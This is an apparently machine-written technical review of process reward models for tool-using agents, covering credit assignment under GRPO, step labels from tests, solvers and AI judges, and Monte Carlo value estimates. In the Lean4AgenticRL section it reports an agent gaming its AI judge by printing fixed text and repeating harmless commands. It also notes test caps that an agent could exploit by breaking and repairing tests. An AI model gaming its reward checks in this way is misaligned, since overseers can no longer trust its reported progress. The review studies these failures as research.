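# Process reward models for tool-using agents: step labels from tests, AI judges and hindsight

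## Steps, outcomes and rewards in a tool-using agent

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on tasks by calling outside programs, such as a search engine, a command line or a company's booking system. It makes a call, receives the result as text, and chooses its next call based on that result, often dozens of times before it finishes. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the choices behind high-reward attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the end result. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores the individual steps. PRMs come from research on mathematical reasoning in 2022 and 2023. Researchers have since applied them to agents, where attempts are longer and the end result alone gives less information about which steps helped.

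Suppose an agent has to fix a bug that involves two files, A and B, in a software project. By the end, four tests that failed at the start must pass, and another 100 that already passed must still pass. The agent takes six steps.

| Step | Action | What comes back | Target tests passing (of 4) | Other tests passing (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project | A list with both files | 0 | 100 |
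| 2 | Reads A | The text of A | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | Edits A | Confirmation of the edit | 2 | 95 |
| 4 | Reads B | The text of B | 2 | 95 |
| 5 | Edits B | Confirmation of the edit | 4 | 100 |
| 6 | Submits | End of the attempt | 4 | 100 |

The last two columns give the results the tests would produce if someone ran them at that point. The agent never runs them itself. Step 3 could break B, for example, by changing the arguments of a function that B still calls in the old way. Step 5 then updates B to match.

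Each row is one *step*: a message or tool call from the agent, together with the observation that comes back. The full sequence of steps in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The *policy*, which training changes, is the agent's model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole trajectory, given at the end. For the bug-repair agent, it is 1 if all 104 tests pass after submission and 0 otherwise. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a customer-service agent that talks with a user and calls tools over many turns. The reward is 1 only if the database ends in the correct state.

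A *step reward* is a score that a rule or a model gives to a single step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes programmatic checks, which compare a step with a specification and need no labels, from process reward models (PRMs), which are learned verifiers that need step-level supervision and that a policy can learn to game. A PRM takes the task and the trajectory so far and returns a score for a step. Training one requires *step labels*, which are judgements on individual steps, and getting these labels is most of the difficulty. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which developers generate labelled data, train a PRM, use it to improve the policy or its search, and collect better data from the result.

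### One advantage for the whole attempt

The reason to go to this trouble is *credit assignment*, the division of responsibility for the outcome among the steps. One widely used training method for agents barely attempts it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ earns an outcome reward $R_i$. Every token that the agent wrote in attempt $i$ then receives the same *advantage*:

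$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An advantage measures how much better an action did than the policy's average. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula has an index for the attempt but not for the step, so every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it was good or bad. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

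Suppose that the bug-repair agent makes four attempts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed attempt about −0.58. Suppose also that one failed attempt matches the table through step 4, then makes a typo in B in step 5. Its search, two readings and correct edit to A all receive −0.58, the same as the typo, while the same search in the successful attempt receives +1.73.

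Failed runs by real agents can contain many correct steps. *TRACE* (2026) describes a search agent that had already opened a web page with the workshop fees it needed. Instead of comparing the listed numbers, it searched the page for the phrase "fees greater than", got no match, and answered 0. In all five of the failed runs that the paper dissects, the agent had the answer within reach before one misleading search of this kind led it to fail. Five examples can't show how common this is, but in *AgentProcessBench*, by Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), people labelled between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the steps in failed runs as correct, depending on the kind of task. Judging steps by the final outcome can also overrate them. *TACO* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces a tool call in any run that ends correctly, whether or not the call contributed.

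GRPO's uniform credit is reasonably defensible because its errors are mostly noise, which shrinks with more samples. If all four attempts at the bug open with the same search, the one push of +1.73 on that search cancels the three of −0.58. Over enough attempts, a step gets a net positive push if it appears more often in successes than in failures, and roughly none if it makes no difference.

Longer trajectories need more samples because the signal for each action is noisier. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts a grade-school mathematics solution at 3 to 10 steps. Agents in one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The survey estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single turn. Elsewhere it says, more soundly, that no universal multiplier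 exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the steps vary together. If all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The training recipe in *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a model for business software, discards such groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. It still uses a single reward for each trajectory, except that tokens in a malformed tool call get a fixed negative advantage.

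*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies a bias that more samples would not remove. Models tend to call a tool again after a call fails, so failed attempts contain many retries. If failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, the negative credit for tool calls outweighs the positive credit, even when most attempts succeed. A common averaging method worsens this bias by weighting every token equally, which gives long failed attempts extra influence. In the paper's experiments, that weighting alone turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches. In a failed attempt, tool calls that worked and successful recoveries from errors receive the same penalty as the errors themselves.

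The effect showed up when a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained to do mathematics with a code tool. The model first improved, then fell below a reference that used no tools. It kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. The arithmetic behind the effect doesn't depend on model size, but all the models in this work are small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the work doesn't show how strongly the effect would hit a frontier model.

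### Three meanings of a good step

Scoring steps separately requires a definition of a good step. The literature uses "good step" for at least three properties, often without distinguishing them.

A step is *correct in itself* if it is sound given the information available when the agent took it. Examples include a valid inference, a sensible query, and an accurate reading of what a tool returned. A competent person can judge this without knowing how the attempt ended.

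A step can *raise the success probability*, which is the chance that the current policy will complete the task from a given state. This effect depends on the policy as well as the step. After step 3 in the table, a strong agent will very likely go on to repair B, while a weak one may never find out that anything broke, so the same edit is worth more to the strong agent.

A step can also have *caused the outcome*, in the sense that this attempt would have ended differently if the agent had done something else at that point. Zhang's survey requires the comparison to start from the same state and to specify both the alternative action and how the agent continues afterwards. The size of the effect depends on the alternative chosen. If the alternative is whatever the policy would typically have done, and the results are averaged over many reruns, the causal effect of an action is the expected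 change in success probability. Step labels are assigned within single attempts, where whether a step caused the outcome and how much it changed the probability of success can differ.

A sensible step can lower an agent's chance of success. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success, and searching the most likely folder has a 60% chance of finding the faulty file. Finding the file raises the chance of success to 70%, while not finding it lowers the chance to 35%. The search is a good choice because it raises the chance of success to 56% on average. If it finds nothing, though, the step is marked good when judged on correctness but bad when judged on the change in success probability. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, make the same observation about mathematics, where a logically correct step need not make a correct final answer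 more likely.

A step can lower the probability of success without causing failure, as when an agent makes a wrong edit and later undoes it. Suppose the agent deletes a needed line from file A, notices the crash two steps later, restores the line and goes on to fix the bug. The deletion lowered the success probability, because in some continuations the agent would never have noticed the mistake, but in this attempt it only delayed success slightly. If the crash message happened to lead the agent to file B, however, the deletion helped. The final score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require rerunning the attempt without the deletion.

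Lucky guesses are the awkward case for training. Suppose an agent edits file B without having read it, and the edit happens to be right. The step is unsound as a piece of work, but it puts the correct text in the file, so it sharply raises the probability of success and is a cause of the eventual success. Under two of the three meanings, it should therefore be rewarded.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports how many solutions with the right final answer contained at least one wrong step, as judged by people. The share was 12.4% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and 3.8% for a model trained with a PRM. However, the second model had also started from human-written solutions, and the first had not. A third model started from human-written solutions, learned from final answers,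 and had an outcome-trained reward model pick among its samples. Its share was 3.7%. These results show that right answers can rest on wrong steps, but they leave it unclear how much of the improvement comes from scoring steps.

### Origins in mathematics

That 2022 work, from DeepMind, was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the rest incorrect, which yielded 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. The instructions therefore already combined correctness with the prospect of success. When choosing among 96 sampled solutions, the PRM had a final-answer error rate of 14.1%, only slightly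 below the 14.8% of a reward model trained on outcomes.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used a stronger base model, harder problems from the MATH dataset and far more labels, with 800,000 covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and training used the labels only up to the first mistake. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, ahead of both an outcome-trained model and a majority vote. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the base model's training data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

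The two large reward models were trained on quite different data, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. A smaller comparison using identical data also favoured process labels, but those labels came from the large PRM rather than from people. More important for agents, the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the PRM's scores, so the result applies to choosing among finished solutions and doesn't show that step rewards produce a better policy.

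Human labels on this scale are expensive, so researchers next tried to do without them. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the last step good if at least one continuation reached the known answer. The paper defines the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". This measures a step's probability of leading to success rather than its correctness, but the model trained on these labels is still called a "process reward model". Training on its step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. An outcome reward model had already raised it to 81.8%, so scoring individual steps added 2.3 percentage points.

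Most later PRMs use this approach. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists continuations and the judgements of stronger models as the usual sources of labels. The scores of two PRMs may therefore measure different properties.

### What changes with tools

Steps are easier to score in mathematical reasoning than in tool use. In mathematics, the text contains the whole problem and the solution so far, a bad step wastes only the words in it, and the solver can discard it. Most of these advantages are lost when an agent uses tools.

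Some actions are irreversible, such as the erroneous emails and deleted files that Fan and colleagues mention. If such a step ruins the task, the success probability falls and the outcome reward reflects the failure. But a step may also cause harm without affecting the task. For example, an agent that sends a confused message to the wrong customer and then books the right flight will pass a check of the booking alone. Neither the outcome nor the success probability reflects harm outside the definition of success, so a label has to cover it by other means, such as a rule or a judgement on the step itself.

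Agents also have to explore. A mathematics problem states its premises, but the bug-repair agent has to find out which files matter, and some of its searches will find nothing. Fan and colleagues give a neutral label to reasonable steps that bring little progress, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error page. Lightman and colleagues used their neutral label for ambiguous steps, such as one that was technically valid but subtly misleading. In mathematics, training could ignore everything after the first error, but agents often recover from errors. Fan and colleagues therefore mark every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something independent, and then judge later steps afresh.

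A third difference is that part of the system's state is hidden from the agent. The agent sees only the results of its database queries and the files it lists in a folder. An action that looks foolish to someone who knows the whole system may have been the best choice given what the agent had seen. Zhang notes that most credit assignment methods do not separate bad decisions from missing information.

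The missing information also affects whoever labels the steps afterwards. Zhang gives a small proof that the text of the trajectories can be insufficient even to tell whether an action helped or hurt. For example, every logged attempt might succeed, half with tool X and half with tool Y, while the choice of tool happened to match some server condition that nobody recorded. X might have worked everywhere and Y only where the agent used it, or the reverse. Both cases would produce identical logs, so a labeler couldn't tell which was true from the logs alone. Going back to the state before the choice and trying the other tool would distinguish them.

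Finally, tools make it difficult to return to an earlier step. Math-Shepherd's labels depend on continuing from the middle of a solution, which for text requires little more than giving the model the same words again. For an agent, it requires restoring the environment to its earlier state. Web pages change between visits, services time out or limit the number of requests, and a human user will not repeat a conversation eight times in the same way. Zhang adds that feeding the text history back to the model restores none of this, so the new run may start from a different state even though the text is the same. Restoring the state is easy for the bug-repair agent because its environment is a folder of files. A developer can copy that folder after any step and run all 104 tests on the copy.

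## Labelling steps with automated tests and rule checks

If a developer runs all 104 tests after each of the bug-repair agent's steps, they can use the results to label the steps without human or AI judgement. But few tasks come with a test suite, and even in software most steps leave the code unchanged, so developers also use simpler checks. From shallowest to deepest, a program can check whether a tool call has a valid format, whether it ran without an error, whether it used the right tool with the right arguments, whether the agent has reached a subgoal, and whether the test results have changed. Deeper checks measure progress on the task more directly but need more preparation. A format check needs only the tool's specification, while a test-suite check needs tests written for that task.

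### Format and execution

A format check compares a tool call with the tool's specification. If the agent's edit to file A lacks a file path, a program can penalise the step without any information about the bug. The check is almost always right about the format, but it also passes a well-formed edit to the wrong file. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the check only as a penalty, subtracting 0.25 from a step's advantage if the agent's output has an invalid format.

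An execution check labels a step using what the tool returned. It catches an attempt to read a file that doesn't exist, but it misses useless steps that run without an error, such as listing the same folder ten times. Good steps can also produce errors. An agent that runs a test to reproduce a bug needs the test to fail, and a check based only on whether the command succeeded can't distinguish this failure from a mistyped command.

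Rewards for these surface properties seem to add little. Cui and colleagues reimplemented G-RA, a method that rewards well-formed calls and preferred tools in attempts whose final reward passes a threshold. Their G-RA agent solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, while an agent trained with GRPO solved 58.2%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the G-RA agent solved 34.1% and the GRPO agent 33.9%. The GRPO agent already had a format penalty, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of rewarding particular tool choices.

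### Comparing each action with a solver's choice

Checking the tool and its arguments requires a reference for the right call. For the bug repair, a developer could compare each edit with the known fix, but that would penalize correct repairs that differ from it. This problem largely disappears in tasks where a solver can compute all the best moves from any position. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on three games of this kind. The solver gives +1 for a best move, 0 for any other legal move, and −1 for an illegal or unreadable one.

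The definition of a best move depends on the game. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions and gives +1 to every move that begins one. In Sudoku, it gives +1 for a correct digit in a cell whose digit the rules already force. If there is no such cell, it gives +1 for a correct digit in a cell with the fewest remaining candidates. A correct digit elsewhere gets 0 and a wrong digit gets −1. In Minesweeper, the solver goes through all mine layouts that fit the visible board and computes each cell's probability of hiding a mine. It gives +1 for opening a cell that is certainly safe or flagging a certain mine. If neither is possible, it gives +1 for the least risky guess.

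The Minesweeper solver does not use the actual mine layout, so a careful guess that hits a mine still earns +1, and a reckless guess that happens to be safe earns 0. These labels measure whether a step is correct given what the player could know.

During training, the model proposes four moves at each position and the solver scores all of them. The game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves, and training compares each score with the average of the four. If the scores are +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0, so the best move (+1) becomes more likely and the illegal move (−1) becomes less likely. If all four scores are equal, training skips the position. The table gives the percentage of games won.

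| Game | Before training | GRPO | Solver labels | The solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

The differences are large, but better labels may not explain all of them. Yuan and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of responses to the first position of each game, 256 per update, but not on total rollout compute. The solver also steers each game towards good positions by choosing which move to play. In Sokoban, a version with solver labels but without the four-way comparison or the steering won 22.6% of games, which keeps most of the gain over GRPO. The reported error bars, at most about five points, cover five evaluation runs of the same trained model, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

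A more basic gap is that Yuan and colleagues do not test whether step rewards work better than imitation. If a solver knows the best moves, a developer could simply train the model to copy them. They do report some benefit outside the games. After training on mathematics and the games, a model completed 16.1% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, if its game training used solver labels, and 11.0% if it used GRPO.

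Most tools have no solver, so Yuan and colleagues also tried replacing the solver with a stronger language model. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. At each point in a conversation, DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed three actions. It had access to information hidden from the Qwen model, including the reference solution. A program gave the Qwen model's tool call +1 if it matched one of the proposals after normalisation, and a language model compared ordinary messages by meaning.

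On held-out airline tasks, the student succeeded in 46.4% of trials, against 34.8% with GRPO. On held-out retail tasks, it succeeded in 55.3%, against 43.4%. The airline set has only 23 tasks with three trials each, so the difference there is eight trials. In telecom, a domain absent from training, the student succeeded in 22.5% of trials and the untrained model in 20.2%, but the untrained model solved 7.0% of tasks in all three trials, against the student's 4.4%. The labels are also less complete than a solver's, because a good action that appears in none of the three proposals earns 0, the same as a useless one.

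### Checking whether a stage is complete

A subgoal check tests whether the agent has reached a required intermediate state, regardless of the steps it took. In the bug repair, one subgoal might be to reproduce the failure and another to locate its cause. A developer can write these conditions by hand for one task, but training uses thousands of tasks.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) generates the conditions automatically. The agent first explores the environment and writes a plan. A language model then translates the plan into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The translation divides the work into stages, with conditions that must hold when the agent enters and leaves each one. A language model also assigns every step to a stage. Lean or Python code evaluates the conditions that a program can decide, and an AI judge decides the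 rest.

Every step in a stage shares the stage's verdict $\beta$, which is +1 if the exit conditions hold and −1 if they don't. With an outcome reward $\alpha$ of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the reward for a step is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if the attempt succeeds} \\ -1 + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A completed stage therefore earns −0.8 in a failed attempt, and an incomplete one earns −1.2. Training compares these rewards among steps from the same kind of stage across attempts, so a step with −0.8 can still receive a positive advantage. The method applies stage verdicts only to groups in which either no attempts succeed or at least 75% do, where outcome rewards give the least stable signal. The verdicts let it learn from tasks on which every attempt fails, which plain GRPO can't do.

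The agent soon found easy ways to satisfy the AI judge, such as printing fixed text or repeating harmless commands. Wang and colleagues therefore added six rules that penalise pointless behaviour, including running the same command a third time in a row, issuing commands that only wait, and taking no action in a turn. A step that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1 or less, whatever the stage verdict. After a short training run without these penalties, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with them, and issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. The shallow rule checks helped considerably here because they penalised actions that could fool the judge's deeper check.

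Lean can guarantee that a program combines the conditions as written, but the language model may still have mistranslated the plan, assigned a step to the wrong stage or misjudged the evidence. Wang and colleagues had Claude audit 1,200 attempts, and it found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the stage assignments and 4.8% of the stage verdicts. The researchers reviewed 180 of these audit results and disagreed with one. Wrong verdicts most often arose when the judge received only part of a long context.

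Full training raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In a shorter comparison, an agent trained on outcomes alone improved for 15 updates, then fell back to about its starting level by the 20th, while the agent with stage rewards kept improving for all 30. The reported ablations remove the plan and the rule penalties, but none replaces the Lean conditions with ordinary code or a plain AI judge. The results are therefore stronger evidence for stage rewards than for using Lean.

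Writing verifiers for each stage of a task removes the need for an AI judge but takes much more preparation. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark of 69 programming projects with 5 to 15 stages each. They call a stage a "step", but each one is a complete request with a time budget of two to four hours and contains many tool calls. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it version by version to 5.5. The verifier for each stage runs that version's official test suite. In most projects, the verifiers also check that earlier features still work. A stage passes only if every check passes.

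Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the nine models evaluated, passed 56.8% of the stages but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole projects. An outcome reward would score the rest of those attempts as failures, although many contain correctly completed stages. Zeng and colleagues use the verifiers to evaluate agents rather than to train them, so how much the verifiers would improve training is unknown.

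Even these verdicts don't fully solve credit assignment. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the stages that followed a passed stage but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Differences in difficulty between projects probably explain part of the gap. But each stage also starts from the agent's earlier code, so a failure at stage five may come from a mistake at stage two.

### Measuring progress with the test suite

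Cui and colleagues use test results to score individual tool calls. They assign each state a *potential*, a number that measures progress, and reward each step with the resulting change in potential. The potential depends on which files the agent has seen and which tests pass.

The file part uses a list of relevant files taken from the dataset's annotations or the known fix. Each file's exposure starts at 0, rises to 0.2 once its path appears in search results, and reaches 1.0 once the agent has seen its contents. Exposure never falls, so reading a file again adds nothing. A failed read also adds nothing, because the score depends on what the tool returned, not the command. The file potential $\Phi_{\text{files}}$ is the average exposure.

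For the tests, let $p$ be the share of target tests that now pass, and $b$ the share of previously passing tests that now fail. The test potential is

$$\Phi_{\text{tests}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b>0]$ is 1 if any test has regressed and 0 otherwise. The fixed penalty of 0.1 is there because a project may have 10 or 100 times as many existing tests as target tests, so that one regression would barely change $b$. The overall potential and the reward for step $t$ are

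$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,\Phi_{\text{files},t} + 0.2\,\Phi_{\text{tests},t}, \qquad r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

In the bug repair, A and B are the relevant files. The initial search lists both, so the file potential rises to 0.2 and the step earns 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Reading A raises its exposure from 0.2 to 1.0 and the average from 0.2 to 0.6, so the step earns 0.02. The edit to A fixes half the target tests but breaks 5 of the other 100, so the test potential becomes 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375 and the step earns 0.075. The remaining rows are calculated the same way.

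| Step | Action | File potential | Test potential | Overall potential | Reward | With backward credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| 2 | Reads A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.055 |
| 3 | Edits A | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| 4 | Reads B | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.0425 |
| 5 | Edits B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
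| 6 | Submits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.25, the final potential, and any other route to the same final state would give the same total. An agent can't collect extra reward by breaking a test and then repairing it, because it loses and regains the same amount.

The last column adds *backward credit*, which passes part of each reward to the steps before it:

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

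Reading B earns only 0.02 by itself, but it made the successful edit possible. The edit comes one step later and earns 0.125, so the reading gains 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.0225 and its credit rises to 0.0425. The formula takes only timing into account, so reading an irrelevant file just before editing B would have gained the same 0.0225.

Cui and colleagues add this credit to an outcome advantage, which is the attempt's outcome reward minus the average for the other attempts at the task. With one success in four attempts, the successful attempt has an outcome advantage of +1 and each failed one has −0.33. In the earlier failed attempt, if the typo in B makes all four target tests and 20 of the other 100 fail, the typo has a total advantage of −0.45 and the correct edit to A has −0.27. The labels now separate the two steps, but training still discourages the correct edit. On a harder task, with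 one success in the 16 attempts that the method uses per task, a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of only −0.07, and the correct edit's total is about zero.

Running the tests after every change could slow training considerably, so the method replays each change in a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. In one training run with 9,600 attempts, a test run took 7.3 seconds on average, but most of that time overlapped with the agent's work. Testing delayed each attempt by about 2 seconds, while generating text took more than 5 minutes.

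That figure applies to repairing issues. When the agent writes an entire repository, one test run takes about 309 seconds, and the system needs four parallel copies for each attempt. For most attempts, tests are still running when the agent finishes. For this task, the method also drops the file potential and counts passing tests directly. It caps the gain from one step at three tests and the loss at six. These caps weaken the protection against breaking and repairing tests, because an agent that breaks 30 tests in one step loses credit for only six, but earns credit for all 30 if it repairs them three at a time.

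The main experiments trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on 1,952 Python issues. The table shows the percentage of issues solved on each benchmark and the average number of turns on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without potentials | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |
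| SWE-MILE without the test potential | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4 | 38.3 | 94.4 |
| SWE-MILE without the file potential | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE in full | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |

The 4.4-point difference between the full method and the version without potentials is the fairest estimate of what the step rewards contribute, because the GRPO agent also computes the outcome advantage differently. The test potential matters more than the file potential on both benchmarks. The step rewards also reduce the number of turns from about 115 to 82. Raising the weight of either potential too far reduces performance, especially for the test potential.

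Two rival methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, used the same test counts and file exposures to find matching states across attempts, and reached 58.4% and 59.9% on SWE-bench Verified. So SWE-MILE's advantage doesn't come only from having more information. However, the scores are from each run's best checkpoint and are reported without any spread across training runs, so differences of a point or two between versions could easily be noise.

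### Missing, weak and wrong tests

SWE-MILE depends on tests that existed before training began. Its datasets supply target tests for every issue, but developers must write a separate parser for each programming language's test output. The system must also be able to replay the agent's changes exactly. For tasks without tests, developers have to generate some or train a verifier to use instead.

Even a good test suite leaves most steps without a label of their own. In the run with 9,600 attempts, only about one turn in twelve changed the repository. The file potential labels some of the other turns, but only for files on the list. If the agent reads a file that isn't on the list and correctly rules it out as the cause of the bug, the step earns 0. A turn that produces a sound plan also earns 0, apart from any backward credit from later steps.

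A wrong test is more harmful than a missing one, because it produces a label that looks just as reliable as a correct one. Suppose one of the four target tests for the bug requires behaviour that nobody asked for. A correct repair then reaches a test potential of only 0.75, and an edit that adds the unwanted behaviour earns another 0.05, more than twice the reward for reading B. Tests can also be too weak. If the code must handle empty lists but no test includes one, an edit to B that fails on empty lists still earns the full 0.125.

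Such defects are common even in widely used benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI annotation project in which reviewers flagged 61.1% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. The project produced SWE-bench Verified, which keeps only tasks that passed the review.

Tests that an agent writes for its own work can also miss its misreadings of the requirements, because the same misreading can enter both the code and the tests. Zeng and colleagues describe an attempt in which Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but sized some elements incorrectly. The public tests included two for that type of layout, and the hidden tests included 22. Successful attempts more often used an independent check, such as comparing the program's output with that of the original application.

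*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving the two jobs to separate agents. A test agent sees the issue and the faulty code, but not the repair agent's work. It has up to five attempts to produce a test that runs properly and fails on the faulty code. The system then freezes the test so that the repair agent can't change it. Failing on the faulty code is a weak requirement, since a test that checks for the wrong behaviour will often fail there too. For training and evaluation, Tao and colleagues therefore also check that each test passes on the reference fix.

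Before special training, only 22.2% of the test agent's attempts met both conditions, and feedback from its tests lowered the repair agent's solve rate. The same repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified with no generated tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test agent, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the feedback helped therefore depended on the quality of the tests. The repair agent used the feedback to revise its work, not as a training reward, but tests this poor would also give wrong step labels.

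Tao and colleagues then trained the test agent with rewards that depend on a third check. They ran each test on up to eight candidate repairs that official tests had already marked as right or wrong. A test that met both earlier conditions earned a reward of 0.2, or 1 if it also classified all the candidates correctly. After this training, the share of tests meeting both earlier conditions rose to 62.2%.

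*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts generated tests through a longer series of checks. Its system removes a working feature from an open-source project, asks agents to rebuild it, and derives the tests from the behaviour of the original code. Each task runs in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in both containers with the feature missing and pass in all four with the original code, which screens out tests with unstable results. Unstable tests can also affect step labels. If one of the 100 other tests in the bug repair fails at random after an edit, the edit loses 0.021, which is about the same as the reward for reading a relevant file.

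An AI reviewer also looks for assertions that the task description doesn't justify, such as those requiring exact wording or an incidental order of results. An agent then attempts each task four times, and a reviewer judges each solution and compares its judgement with the test result. Ye and colleagues reject the task if this shows that the tests accept wrong solutions or reject right ones. They also search for leftover traces of the original solution, and drop tasks on which a strong model always succeeds or always fails. Some defects will get through because the reviewer is a language model. Even so, training on 3,000 of the filtered tasks gave better results on three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 uncleaned, unfiltered tasks.

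Yuan and colleagues measured how much wrong step labels reduce success by corrupting their Sokoban solver's output. When they swapped +1 and 0 on a random 20% of legal moves, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, not far above GRPO's 12.2%. With 40% swapped it was 16.8%, so the exact relationship between label errors and success is unclear. Errors from a faulty test may be worse than these random ones, because the test gives the same wrong result every time and extra samples don't cancel it out.

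Tests validated on the original code and finished solutions can also mislabel steps, because a test that gives the right result on finished code can still give a misleading one on half-finished code. Suppose the agent's edit to A renames a function that the whole project uses, and no test can run until the agent has updated B as well. All 104 tests fail after the first edit, so the test potential drops to −0.6 and the edit earns −0.12. The edit to B then earns 0.32. Backward credit raises the first edit only to about −0.065, so its label stays negative even if the edit was necessary for the repair and the agent reliably completes the change.

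## Estimating a step's value by continuing from it

A developer can judge that first edit more fairly by returning to the state right after it, letting the agent finish the task several times, and counting the successes. If the agent nearly always goes on to update B, most of these attempts will pass all 104 tests, and the edit earns a good label even though every test fails right after it. To label any step this way, the developer needs only a check of the final result. Researchers call this *Monte Carlo estimation* because it estimates a probability by random sampling.

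Let $V(s)$ be the success probability of state $s$ under the current policy. If $k$ of $K$ continuations succeed, the estimate of $V(s)$ and the difference made by step $t$ are

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{k}{K}, \qquad \Delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the state before the step and $s_t$ is the state after it, including what the tool returned. The table shows the calculation for the bug repair, with assumed success probabilities. From the start, the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts.

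| Step | Action | Success probability afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Reads A | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Edits A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Reads B | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Edits B | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Submits | 1.00 | 0 |

Reading file A gets more credit than editing it, because an agent that has read the file will often find the right edit. The differences add up to 0.80, the total rise in success probability from 0.20 to 1.00. This probability is therefore a potential, like the test potential in SWE-MILE.

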